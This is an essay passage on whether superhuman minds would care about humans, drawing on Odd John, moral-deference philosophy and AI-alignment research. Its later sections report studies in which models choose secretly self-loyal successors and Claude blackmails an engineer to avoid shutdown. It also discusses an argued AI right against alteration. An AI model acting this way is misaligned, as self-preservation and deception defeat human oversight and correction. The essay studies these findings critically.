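Superhuman minds might care about people without reasoning their way to it. John and Victor have human mothers, and an artificial mind might also inherit human motives. Bostrom considers a detailed computer copy of a particular person's brain. The copy might keep that person's affections even after becoming far more intelligent, though he warns that copying or enhancement could corrupt those affections.

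Machines might also inherit values from human writing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, absorb human values along with human knowledge. They need values to decide what is relevant, because a mind that tried to consider every possible consequence of every action would never finish. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. This shows that an intelligent mind needs some values, but those values need not be moral. A burglar, for example, is good at noticing what is relevant to a theft, such as a loose window or a sleeping dog.

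The values people pass on are also mixed. A mind that inherited them might share our tenderness towards babies and our willingness to eat pigs. If it came to regard people as we regard pigs, those values would not protect us.

Sekatskaya asks whether a mind that could rewrite itself would keep an inherited concern for people. She imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make us stop caring about babies and perhaps enjoy killing them. Most of us would refuse it, even if we were offered a large reward and had no fear of punishment, because we care about babies now. A mind that cared about people would have the same reason to keep its concern for them.

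The argument is sound but limited, and Sekatskaya is wrong to say that others have entirely overlooked this possibility. Bostrom had already argued that an agent normally has reason to keep its final goals, because keeping them makes it more likely to achieve them. But this reason applies equally to bad goals, so a mind that wanted only paperclips would refuse a pill that made it love babies. The thought experiment therefore supports the idea that concern for people could last, but it cannot show that a superhuman mind would have any concern to begin with.

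Sekatskaya adds that the mind must truly identify with its concern for people, and that people must recognise it as an agent with rights, including a right not to be altered without its consent. Otherwise it would only pretend to share their values. Her own example casts doubt on the demand for recognition, because people love babies, who cannot recognise anybody's rights. Concern that depends on being treated well in return is closer to a bargain than to sympathy. If a mind's concern for people were slightly wrong, a strict right against alteration would also prevent its makers from correcting it.

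### Designing a mind that cares

If intelligence doesn't bring good aims by itself, designers could try to supply them. Bostrom notes that if they gave a mind a stable goal, greater intelligence would make it better at pursuing that goal. But the orthogonality thesis doesn't establish how easy it would be to give a mind such a goal.

Designers may also produce good behaviour without good motives. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, a 2026 paper on machines that learn from rewards, describes the moral behaviour of one design as "incidental" and questions whether it makes sense to call the conduct of some other designs moral. Kant's *Groundwork* describes a similar case, in which a shopkeeper charges children the fair price because honesty is good for business. His customers lose nothing while honesty is profitable, but they would have reason to distrust him if it stopped being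 so.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar set a higher standard than behaving as principles of justice require. A being with a sense of justice also has an effective desire to act from those principles. They argue that an artificial mind without feelings could in principle have such a desire. If they are right that a desire can exist without any feeling behind it, Hume's worry that reason needs a passion to move it would not rule out a just machine.

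*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) recommends giving machines empathy and a sense of self, because these helped morality develop in humans and other mammals. A machine that could put itself in others' places would then treat them as it wished to be treated. But a swindler can also use the ability to imagine what others feel. The designers would still have to make the machine care about those feelings, which intelligence does not guarantee.

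### Reasons to cooperate

A mind with no concern for people might still treat them well because it needed them. Sekatskaya compares moral rules to the streamlined bodies of sharks and dolphins, which separately evolved similar shapes because both move through water. Any social species that let its members kill one another would probably die out, so different kinds of intelligent beings might arrive at the same rule against such killing. But the rule would protect members of the group, and ordinary people might not belong to it. John's colonists, for example, cooperate closely with one another but still send the islanders to the pyre.

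Self-interest also gives a mind reason to treat people well only while they are useful to it. Bostrom describes a way around this. A mind might miss out on good deals if its partners could not trust it, so it might rewrite itself to value keeping its earlier commitments for their own sake, and let its partners verify the change. It would then keep its word even after it stopped needing them. In the valley case, such a mind would keep its promise to the villagers for all thirty years.

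The villagers would have to ask for this early, while they could still withhold something the mind wanted. They would also need a reliable way to inspect its goals, since a mind that could rewrite itself might also be able to show them a false copy of those goals.

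## Judging a mind wiser than one's own

People who cannot inspect a superhuman mind's goals might still trust it because it has always seemed wiser than they are. The narrator of *Odd John* trusts John for this reason. He thinks it would have been "utterly wrong" for ordinary people to shoot the *Frome*'s survivors, and that they would have deserved the sternest condemnation for sending the islanders to the pyre. Yet he has "an almost passionate faith" that John was right. He asks who he is to judge beings who proved themselves his superiors every day, in moral insight as well as intelligence.

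Moral deference means accepting a moral judgment because someone else has made it, without seeing the reasons oneself. The narrator's reasoning, with its steps separated, runs as follows:

1. John has better moral insight than the narrator.
2. If someone with better moral insight judges an act right, and the narrator cannot see why, then the narrator is probably missing something.
3. John judges that the killings were right.
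4. So the killings were probably right.

### Evidence of moral insight

John's intelligence alone would not support the first premise, since a brilliant mind may care about nobody. The narrator has some better evidence, because he has watched John help people in trouble, and John risked sinking his own yacht to save the *Frome*'s crew. Other evidence counts against John. In southern Africa, Ng-Gunko finds a pregnant woman whose unborn child he believes to be supernormal. He persuades her to let him induce the birth, she dies, and he carries off the baby. John is indignant, but the only objections the narrator reports from him are that the colonists have no use for an infant and that this one may not be worth the trouble.

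The narrator can recognise moral insight only by using his own moral judgment. If that judgment is reliable enough to count John's kindness in his favour, it should also be reliable enough to count the pyre against him. Otherwise the narrator has no grounds for calling John his moral superior. He could reply that he judges ordinary acts well and extraordinary ones badly, as a beginner can follow a chess master's simple moves but not his sacrifices. But the next few moves show that a master's sacrifice was sound, whereas the colony for which the islanders died sinks within a few years.

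Like the narrator, John once assumed that powerful minds could not blunder. When he was nearly nine, he read Plato, Spinoza and Kant, found steps he could not follow, and looked for some profound truth he had missed. He eventually decided that the steps were mistakes. The narrator objected that John was too young to judge, because he had not yet had certain kinds of experience. John answered that he had never had a religious experience but could still see that such experiences were no evidence that the sun goes round the earth. By the same reasoning, the narrator does not need to share John's experience of "the spirit" to see that it gives John no right to shoot sailors.

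### How much a good record can excuse

The second premise doesn't account for the possibility that a monstrous act is evidence about the person who commits it. Suppose the narrator is 99% sure, before the *Frome* killings, that John is morally wise. Suppose also that a wise person in John's position would kill the sailors one time in a thousand, because there is nearly always a better way, and that a brilliant person without moral insight would do it one time in ten. The killing is then a hundred times more likely if John is not wise, so learning of it cuts the odds that he is wise from 99 to 1 to 99 to 100, or roughly even. If the pyre is equally strong evidence against him, the narrator's confidence should fall to about 1%.

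These figures are invented, and the second killing would count for less if one hidden reason could explain both. But if wise people are less likely than others to do such things, each killing should lower the narrator's opinion of John, and it never does. A defender of the narrator might say that ordinary people have no idea how often a far wiser being would find a good reason to kill. Some religious philosophers defend God in a similar way.

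### Reasons that humans cannot see

Humans struggle to see why an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God would let a small child suffer terribly. Many atheists conclude that there is no good reason, and therefore no such God. Skeptical theists believe in God and deny that humans are in a position to conclude that no good reason exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* illustrates their point with a campsite. A camper who sees no grizzly bear can conclude that there isn't one, but if she sees no tiny insects, she has little reason to conclude that there are none, because she would probably miss them anyway. God's reasons may be similarly hard for humans to detect. The philosopher Michael Bergmann argues that we have no good reason to think that the goods and evils we know of are representative of all those there could be.

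The narrator reasons the same way when he says there must be something about the killings that he is too stupid or insensitive to grasp. But believers hold that God is perfect by nature, so if God exists, God's reasons must be good. Nothing guarantees that John is good, and the killings are a reason to doubt it. Skeptical theists also mainly defend a God who allows suffering, whereas John fires the pistol himself.

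Skeptical theists often compare humans to a small child who cannot understand why her parents let her suffer pain for her own good. Critics reply that a loving parent who could make the child understand would do so, and God can do anything. John, by contrast, tells the narrator his actual reason for shooting the sailors, and the narrator can follow every step but still imagines a deeper reason. John does say, when he describes killing Smithson, that his new outlook involved experience beyond the narrator's grasp, but the narrator needs no such experience to understand John's comparison of the sailors with wolves and tigers.

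The main moral objection to skeptical theism is that it would undermine ordinary morality. Suppose a woman sees a man about to kill a stranger and could easily stop him. If unknown goods might justify God in allowing the killing, they might also justify her in allowing it, so it is no longer clear that she must stop him. Stephen Maitzen develops this objection, which he takes from Michael Almeida and Graham Oppy, in *The Moral Skepticism Objection to Skeptical Theism*. He imagines an armed man who knows nothing of surgery and walks into a jungle field hospital, where a stranger is about to cut open his motionless wife. The man has heard that strangely dressed magicians save dying people by cutting them open. Maitzen thinks the man is allowed to attack the surgeon but has no duty to, because he has good reason to doubt himself. If people understand good and evil as poorly as this man understands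 surgery, they have no duty to prevent killings either.

Michael Rea, in *Skeptical Theism and the “Too Much Skepticism” Objection*, replies that skeptical theists do not think people are nearly as ignorant about good and evil as the objection assumes, and that our duties depend partly on what we know. He also describes a cancer patient who hears from a doctor she barely knows that her chances are good. She cannot rule out that the doctor has some reason to deceive her, but that gives her no reason to disbelieve the news. *The Problem of Evil, Skeptical Theism and Moral Epistemology* (2021), however, argues that the skeptical part of the view threatens to undermine moral knowledge altogether.

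The narrator's position is hard to defend whichever side is right. If Rea is right, the narrator knows that the sailors were innocent, grateful and in John's care, and he should judge the shooting by those facts. The possibility that John had a hidden justification is not evidence that he had one, just as the doctor's possible motive for lying is not evidence of a lie. If Rea is wrong, and doubts about hidden reasons do destroy moral knowledge, the narrator can no longer trust his judgment that John is wise.

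Maitzen also considers how believers respond to people who report commands from God. If a man says that God told him to stop gambling and give the money to charity, his congregation will approve, but if he says that God told him to slaughter everyone in the next town, they will refuse to believe him because the command is so terrible, even though the Old Testament reports similar commands. The islanders had little chance to ask whether real gods would want them dead, because John combined his announcement with a hypnotic technique that worked on people with strong religious convictions.

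People can still learn from a mind that disagrees with them. Rea holds that believing someone is good requires a significant overlap between that person's conduct and our standards, not a perfect match. A superhuman mind that was honest, gentle and fair could therefore tell people that eating meat was wrong, and meat-eaters would have reason to listen. They would find it much harder to keep believing the mind was good if it told them to burn their neighbours.

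### Accepting a verdict and understanding it

In *Moral Testimony*, Alison Hills (2013) asks the reader to imagine wondering whether it is wrong to eat meat. Nobody would object to taking a friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but it seems odd to accept on her word alone that eating them is wrong. *A plea for moral deference* lists terms philosophers have used for this kind of trust, including "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy".

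Hills thinks that a person who defers may gain moral knowledge but not moral understanding, which consists of six abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can work out from the reasons that the act is wrong, and supply the reasons when told that it is wrong. She can also do both in similar new cases. People acquire these abilities mainly through practice, so a wiser person cannot simply pass them on.

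The narrator does not have this kind of understanding. Suppose a lighthouse keeper saw John's yacht and promised to tell no one. If the narrator understood why it was right to shoot the sailors, he could work out whether it would be right to shoot the keeper too. Without that understanding, he would have to ask John. He can repeat the argument about wolves and apes, but he does not rely on it, since he thinks the real justification is beyond him. And if the killings were wrong, there is no justification for him to understand.

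In *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference* (2026), Sarah McGrath similarly argues that moral deference causes unease because people who simply defer cannot do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. She is responding to two other views. Paulina Sliwa thinks the unease comes from badly chosen examples, such as a person who has to ask whether it is wrong to kill innocent people. Williamson thinks it reflects a parochial preference for autonomy, which calls for therapy more than a theory.

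*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that moral deference looks suspicious because deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to judge, is suspicious. If that is the whole explanation, deferring to a morally superior mind should not look suspicious. On McGrath's view, something would still be missing, because people who obeyed a perfect adviser would do right without understanding what made it right. That would be a loss, but a small one if the alternative were to do serious wrong. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) likewise argues that relying on moral testimony can be less than ideal without being bad, and that ignoring a reliable source may bring us no closer to understanding.

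Hills cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should believe women who tell him that certain men are sexist, even when he cannot see why. Like Peter, the narrator admits that he may be morally blind, but he trusts the killer, John, whereas Peter trusts the people whom sexism harms. The narrator also risks a worse mistake, because he is excusing a massacre if John is wrong, while Peter will only think too badly of a few men if the women are wrong.

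In *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, Altepeter quotes Hills's remark that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass" and does not merely have access to one. Someone who can only consult a source of moral guidance may not notice when something has distorted it.

### What could justify trust

People would be foolish never to trust a wiser mind about morality, because it might notice cruelties they overlook. They could start with its record in cases they can check. Suppose it tells a hospital's staff that one of their rules humiliates patients. They see nothing wrong with it, but they talk to the patients, and within a month most of the staff agree with the mind. After fifty such cases, they could reasonably suspend a rule on the mind's word while they looked into it.

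John's successes are mostly in mathematics, machinery and making money, which are little evidence of good moral judgment. In one moral case that the narrator could check, John needed correcting. As a boy, he changed how he treated a friend after seeing the narrator's disgust. The narrator also asks why John rescued the sailors at all if he had to avoid publicity. John answers that his group took the risk hoping to stay hidden, but failed to wipe the men's memories. With skills they learned later, they might have let everyone live.

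A wiser mind may be unable to explain all its reasons, but it can often explain some of them. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes testimony that people mainly defer to from cooperative testimony, which it argues can give them moral understanding. John comes closest to the cooperative kind, because he answers the narrator's protest patiently and offers a comparison that an ordinary person can follow. But a partial explanation supports trust only if the part that people can examine is sound, and his comparison treats friendly witnesses as if they were wolves. Nobody should therefore assume that the reasons he leaves unexplained are sound.

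People should also ask what a mind gains from its verdict. Shooting the sailors protected John's venture, and burning the islanders gave him their island. The colonists' later decision not to build a weapon against the warships deserves more trust, because it left them defenceless. A mind with an interest in its verdict can still be right, as a drowning man is right that somebody should throw him a rope, but others should examine its reasons instead of taking its word.

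Trust is also safer when people can correct a mistake. When John asks for the narrator's help three weeks before the narrator's wedding, the narrator agrees to postpone the wedding for a couple of months. Trusting John carries little risk here, because the narrator can marry Bertha later. But nobody can undo a shooting, and John leaves the *Frome* out of his letters and tells the narrator about it long afterwards, when no objection could save anyone.

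John had time to ask for objections, since several days passed between the rescue and the shooting. He discussed the killings only with Lo and Ng-Gunko, who had as much to gain as he did. He was already in telepathic contact with Langatse, the Tibetan monk, who was forty and had much less at stake, but the narrator does not mention that John asked him.

### Between jest and earnest

Critics differ over how seriously to take the narrator, who calls himself "a very incompetent biographer" in the opening pages. He defends his plan to write John's life by saying that a cat may look at a king, and John asks whether the cat can really see the king. A reviewer at Fantasy Literature reads his nickname, Fido, as a mocking acknowledgement of his faithful service. William Stoddard, writing in Black Gate, finds it telling that the narrator accepts the nickname and never gives his legal name.

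Stoddard offers two readings of the narrator's acceptance of the killings. It may show that the narrator has submitted to a fantasy of superiority, or it may follow from the novel's premise. If John really has superior moral insight, readers who take that seriously may have to accept the killings too. The second reading gives the novelist too much authority. A novelist can tell us that a character is the wittiest man in London, but we still read his jokes and decide whether they are funny. In the same way, readers can accept that John has a superhuman intellect and still judge his moral insight by what he does.

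Stoddard also notices that the narrator refuses to describe how John broke a sexual taboo, to protect his own reputation, but freely describes killings that he never reported to the police. This makes him a doubtful judge of anyone's moral insight. Murray Ewing, who suspects hypnosis, adds in *Odd John by Olaf Stapledon* that John wants the biography to prepare later supernormals for what to expect, which gives John a motive to have the worst episodes played down. The narrator says that he agreed "to my surprise" to postpone his wedding, which fits Ewing's suspicion of hypnosis, though affection could explain it equally well.

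Stapledon subtitled the novel "A Story Between Jest and Earnest". Ewing thinks "Jest" is a defensive way to brush off readers who take offence. Hackwriters calls the subtitle Swiftean. The comparison with Jonathan Swift suits the novel's narrator. Swift's Gulliver comes to revere a race of rational horses and despise his own kind, even though the horses debate whether to exterminate the humanlike Yahoos. Readers can see that Gulliver's admiration has unbalanced him without concluding that the horses are stupid.

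Stapledon probably did share some of John's ideals. Ewing points out that the most advanced beings in two of his other novels, *Last and First Men* and *Star Maker*, also accept their own tragedies as part of a greater whole, and he presumes that the colonists' idea of worship was Stapledon's own. But that doesn't mean Stapledon approved of what John did to other people. His later novel *Sirius* is about an extraordinarily gifted dog, whom the reviewer at Fantasy Literature finds more humane than John. The narrator of *Odd John* also protests that no enterprise could justify such butchery. After describing the pyre, he says that all his sympathies "lie with the view that murder can never be justified", and he sets that view aside only because he admires the murderers.

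## Stories about superhuman minds in the debate on AI

Some writers on AI use stories about superhuman minds to work out what an advanced machine might think of people, and critics reply that the stories mislead. Stories also affect AI directly, because language models learn from them. People in these discussions can easily confuse what an AI would owe humans with what humans would owe it. A machine that could follow moral reasons but felt nothing might owe people honesty while they owed it little. If it could suffer but understood nothing, people might have duties to it even though it had none to them.

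### What a superintelligence might think of people

Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, asks how a sentient artificial superintelligence would judge humanity. He begins with a story of his own, in which alien ships will reach Earth in 2040 and their crews have already picked up our broadcasts and scanned the internet. He asks whether people would carry on with their wars and petty quarrels or try to improve before the aliens arrived. Van Belle thinks a sentient AI is much more likely to arrive than aliens, so he asks the same question about AI.

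He reviews research on ethics between unequal minds, such as humans and animals or humans and extraterrestrials, and finds very few researchers who ask how a superior AI would regard people. He then proposes eight speculative principles that such a mind might hold. He acknowledges that no empirical evidence supports them and that his confidence levels are subjective.

| Principle | What the superior mind would do | Van Belle's confidence |
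|---|---|---|
| "Recurprocity" | Treat lesser beings as it hopes its own successors will treat it | High |
| Increasing morality | Show more kindness and fairness the more sentient it is | Low |
| Moral acuity | Draw finer distinctions, for example by judging individuals separately from humanity | High |
| Variance | Differ from others of its kind more than people do, with better saints and worse villains | High |
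| Insurance | Preserve other species in case it loses something it cannot replace | High |
| Precaution | Protect beings that might be sentient | High |
| Bloodline | Favour its makers as family | Low |
| Gradualism | Give less sentient beings fewer rights and resources | High |

The first principle is close to the Meta-Golden Rule that Vinge credited to Good. It gives a mind a selfish reason to be kind only if its successor will copy its behaviour. That could happen, just as children may learn how to treat the old by watching their parents with their grandparents. Van Belle rates both principles highly, but gradualism conflicts with the first. A mind that gave people less because they were less sentient would set an example that it might regret if its successor followed it.

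He is sensibly cautious about increasing morality, since power may corrupt and an AI could become powerful without becoming more conscious. He is less consistent about what humanity could claim for creating AI. He doubts that a superintelligence would favour its makers, yet he also scores humanity's contributions to creating it. Financial investment gets the highest mark, three pluses, while data quality and the purposes of AI systems get minuses. Most investors want a return, so it is unclear why a superintelligence should thank them. Similarly, Golem had little reason to be grateful to the Pentagon, which had wanted a war planner.

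Van Belle suggests that a superintelligence might value people for experiences it could not have, such as falling in love or enjoying a meal. Being valued in this way would protect people poorly. He remarks that some people value pigs mainly for their taste. Similarly, a superintelligence that valued human heartbreak might cause more of it.

The paper is mainly about how an AI would treat humans, but much of its advice concerns how humans should treat AI. Van Belle recommends training systems mostly on morally good data and designing them to seek satisfaction rather than avoid pain. He concedes that wanting a superintelligence to think well of us is a somewhat selfish motive. It is also unreliable, because if today's systems could suffer, people would owe them decent treatment even if no later mind found out how they were treated.

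### Legal standing

People would have to decide what they legally owed an AI. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, examines whether AI systems should become legal persons, which can hold legal rights and duties. Companies and a river in New Zealand already have this status. Chesterman distinguishes between granting it for convenience, as when a company signs a contract in its own name, and granting it for moral worth, the reason the law eventually recognised enslaved people and married women as full persons.

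He concludes that most legal systems could make an AI a legal person, but that none has to and none should for now. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. He also thinks no AI has shown that it is conscious, which is his test for moral worth. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would presumably object to that test, since they think an artificial mind without feelings could have a sense of justice.

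Fiction supplies some of the vocabulary of this debate. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, people once rose up against "thinking machines" in the Butlerian Jihad and banned any machine made in the likeness of a human mind. Chesterman calls one of his four policy options, a ban on self-aware or self-replicating machines, "neo-Butlerian". The other options are to reserve legal personality for humans and their institutions, to let AI act on people's behalf without personhood, and to agree on common standards through an international charter. Unlike a novelist, lawmakers would have to define "likeness to a human mind" in terms that a court could apply to software, which Chesterman thinks would be hard.

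Licences, liability and sanctions depend on the state's power to make people obey, and a superintelligence might foresee and defeat any attempt to restrain it. Human law would then be as powerless as Hume's weak creatures. Chesterman observes that we may eventually have to ask whether AI will recognise us, rather than whether the law recognises AI.

### Arguing from fiction

When Eliezer Yudkowsky introduces people to advanced AI, they often ask whether he means something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He calls the mistake behind this reply generalising from fictional evidence. People who make it do not believe the films, but they treat them like an episode from history and ask whether building a very clever AI led to nuclear war last time.

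One reason not to treat stories as forecasts is that storytellers choose events that entertain. Yudkowsky cites Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, although this may be more likely than human heroes defeating an army of robots. A story also has to pick one course of events, whereas a forecaster can say that the stock market has a 60% chance of rising. Each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true. If a plot depends on ten independent details that each have a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is less than 3%.

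Yudkowsky also worries that a film determines which questions people ask. Someone who starts from *The Matrix* will wonder whether humans or machines would win a war. They may never consider how many different kinds of artificial mind are possible, or that one of them might win without a fight.

Yudkowsky once made the mistake of treating fiction as evidence himself. Someone had argued that Vinge expected little from linking brains to computers, because a man with such a link in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending a fictional character.

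His warning applies to hopeful stories as well as frightening ones. Neither the Culture's Minds nor Williamson's humanoids are evidence of whether real superintelligences would be courteous or take away our kitchen knives. But a reader who thinks the humanoids are wrong to operate on Sledge's brain has a reason to reject the principle they act on, even if nobody builds such a robot. Van Belle's aliens are a fair way to raise a question, but they could mislead readers about AI because they suggest a visitor whose values formed elsewhere, whereas people partly shape an AI's values.

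### Chiang's comparison with corporations

Some stories about AI come from the people who warn against it. In 2017 Elon Musk described an AI built to pick strawberries that keeps improving itself and destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay published that December, Chiang argues that the people who imagine such a machine are describing their own companies, which pursue one goal, grow exponentially, ignore the harm they do and crush their rivals. He thinks it would be just as reasonable to imagine a superintelligence as a benevolent genie, or as a mathematician who proves theorems too abstract for humans to understand.

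Chiang thinks the strawberry machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. He used to find it odd that an AI could solve problems no human could but lack insight. Then he noticed that the world already contains powerful machines without it: "we just call them corporations." The people who run corporations can reflect, but the market does not reward them for it. He concludes that the warnings are sincere but reveal more about technologists, who cannot imagine moderation as a virtue, than about AI.

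Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replies that a resemblance doesn't show whether a danger is real. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody infers that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one. This is a good objection, because Chiang may be right about why Musk imagined a greedy machine, and such a machine could still be a real danger.

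Chiang's comparison also partly supports the fear he wants to dismiss. Corporations consist of people capable of insight, yet he thinks they behave badly because of what the market rewards. Developers train AI systems with rewards too, so a system might pursue a harmful goal for a similar reason. He expects a superintelligence to see the folly of strawberry fields, but this assumes that intelligence improves a mind's goals, contrary to the orthogonality thesis. Even his harmless mathematician would need electricity, and might want more than people could spare.

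Chiang's essay is mainly about what technology companies owe the public, rather than what people and AI owe each other. The comparison works well for that purpose whether or not superintelligence is dangerous. He points out that people discuss how to make AI friendly after failing to teach corporations any ethics, perhaps because designing a friendly AI is more fun to think about than regulating an industry.

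### Stories as training text

A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, including novels, film plots and essays about dangerous AI. Developers then train it to behave as a helpful assistant. Some researchers worry that a model which has read many accounts of treacherous machines will behave like one when told it is an AI. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means that a system acts against its developers' intentions.

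In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training four models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained the first on ordinary text. For the second, they removed most writing about AI, including stories with villains such as HAL 9000. They trained the third and fourth on ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the data. The AIs chose badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's. Each model then answered thousands of questions with two options. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own.

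The model trained on ordinary text picked the bad option 45% of the time. Without the writing about AI, the rate fell to 31%. Documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%, and documents about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%. On a second set of questions, which had no matching documents, good examples still cut the rate from 40% to 6%, but bad examples made no difference. The benefit of the good examples lasted through later training as an assistant, after which the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the one with good examples.

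The results for bad examples are harder to interpret. After the assistant training, the model that had been trained on them throughout chose the bad option 21% of the time, less often than the ordinary model. But when the researchers added the bad documents only at the end of the first stage, the rate was 73.5% before the assistant training and 43% after it. The timing of such documents may therefore matter more than their presence.

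These documents included passages of science fiction, but most were in other forms, such as news articles, lectures and research papers. The researchers wrote them to match the dangers in the test. Tice and colleagues also tried long fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but it worked much less well. They suggest that novels spend too many words on plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to apply lessons from *Huckleberry Finn* to the design of its successor. This is some reason to doubt that *Odd John* or *Watchmen* by itself has much effect on a chatbot.

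OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a less encouraging test from March 2026. The company trained a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini, on 230,000 of the same documents, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On the multiple-choice questions, good examples helped and bad ones hurt, though less than before. In realistic conversations and tasks, there was no consistent difference between the effects of the two kinds of document. In conversation, models trained on either kind mostly did as well as or better than a model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that any writing about misbehaving AI may make the subject more salient to a model, however the story ends. It tested only one collection of documents, so others might work better.

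In an earlier test, Anthropic's model Claude sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they suspect that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction usually does. It behaved worse when the AI in a similar scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. They then trained a model on invented stories about AIs that behave admirably, none of them specifically about blackmail, and it misbehaved less. Training on a larger collection, which also included documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though this doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the stories.

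The same team found that examples of good conduct worked better when they included reasons. Training on about 10,000 cases in which an AI simply did not take an unethical shortcut reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. This fits Hills's account of moral understanding, since a person who knows why an act is wrong can recognise a similar wrong in a new case. But an AI that explains its values well may still not care about them.

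Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about a fictional charter for choosing trading ships, then on 8,192 practice cases in which following the charter also maximised profit. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. If 164 of the practice cases (2%) favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

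Human characters can influence a model too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. Some characters had more influence than others. When helpful and dismissive characters had different odd habits, a model picked up the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10% of the time. Characters linked to famous universities also had more influence than otherwise identical characters linked to less famous ones.

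If this effect holds for published fiction, the most worrying characters may be polite, brilliant helpers who are sure they know best, because an assistant has more in common with them than with an obvious villain like a killer robot. But nobody has shown that the effect holds for published fiction. *Story Imprinting* trained models on thousands of stories at once, each only 500 to 1,000 words long with hardly any plot, whereas a novel is a tiny part of a model's usual training data.

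All these experiments measure how an AI behaves towards people. They do not address what it owes them, or what people would owe a mind whose character they had chosen by selecting what it read.

### How developers want their models to regard people

AI companies also write down how they want their models to think about people. Anthropic published a new version of its constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026), the company is betting that models that can reason about values will be safer than models that only follow guardrails. Anthropic writes in the constitution that the makers of powerful AIs "have a chance to help them embody the best in humanity". The company encourages Claude to see itself as a new kind of entity, different from the AIs of science fiction, and not to think of humans and AIs as opposing camps. It also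 asks Claude, for now, to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. A model should ordinarily follow the instructions of the people it works for, within limits that OpenAI sets. The humanoids would fail this standard because they claim to serve people but ignore nearly everything people tell them.

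Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to use judgment where no rule applies, and both keep humans in charge. Anthropic puts more weight on the character it hopes Claude will have, and OpenAI on serving what people want. The difference would matter most if a model became much wiser than its users. A model of good character might overrule them for their own good, while one that followed their instructions might help them do something foolish. Anthropic tries to guard against the first risk by protecting human oversight, and OpenAI tries to guard against the second by setting rules against serious harm. But oversight protects people only while they can notice and correct what a model does, and a superhuman mind might leave them unable to do either.

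The Model Spec is mainly about what a model should do for people. Anthropic's constitution also covers what people might owe Claude, since the company is uncertain whether Claude has moral status. If it does, people owe it some justification for retraining it without its consent. Claude could have duties to people even without moral status, if it can act for moral reasons.
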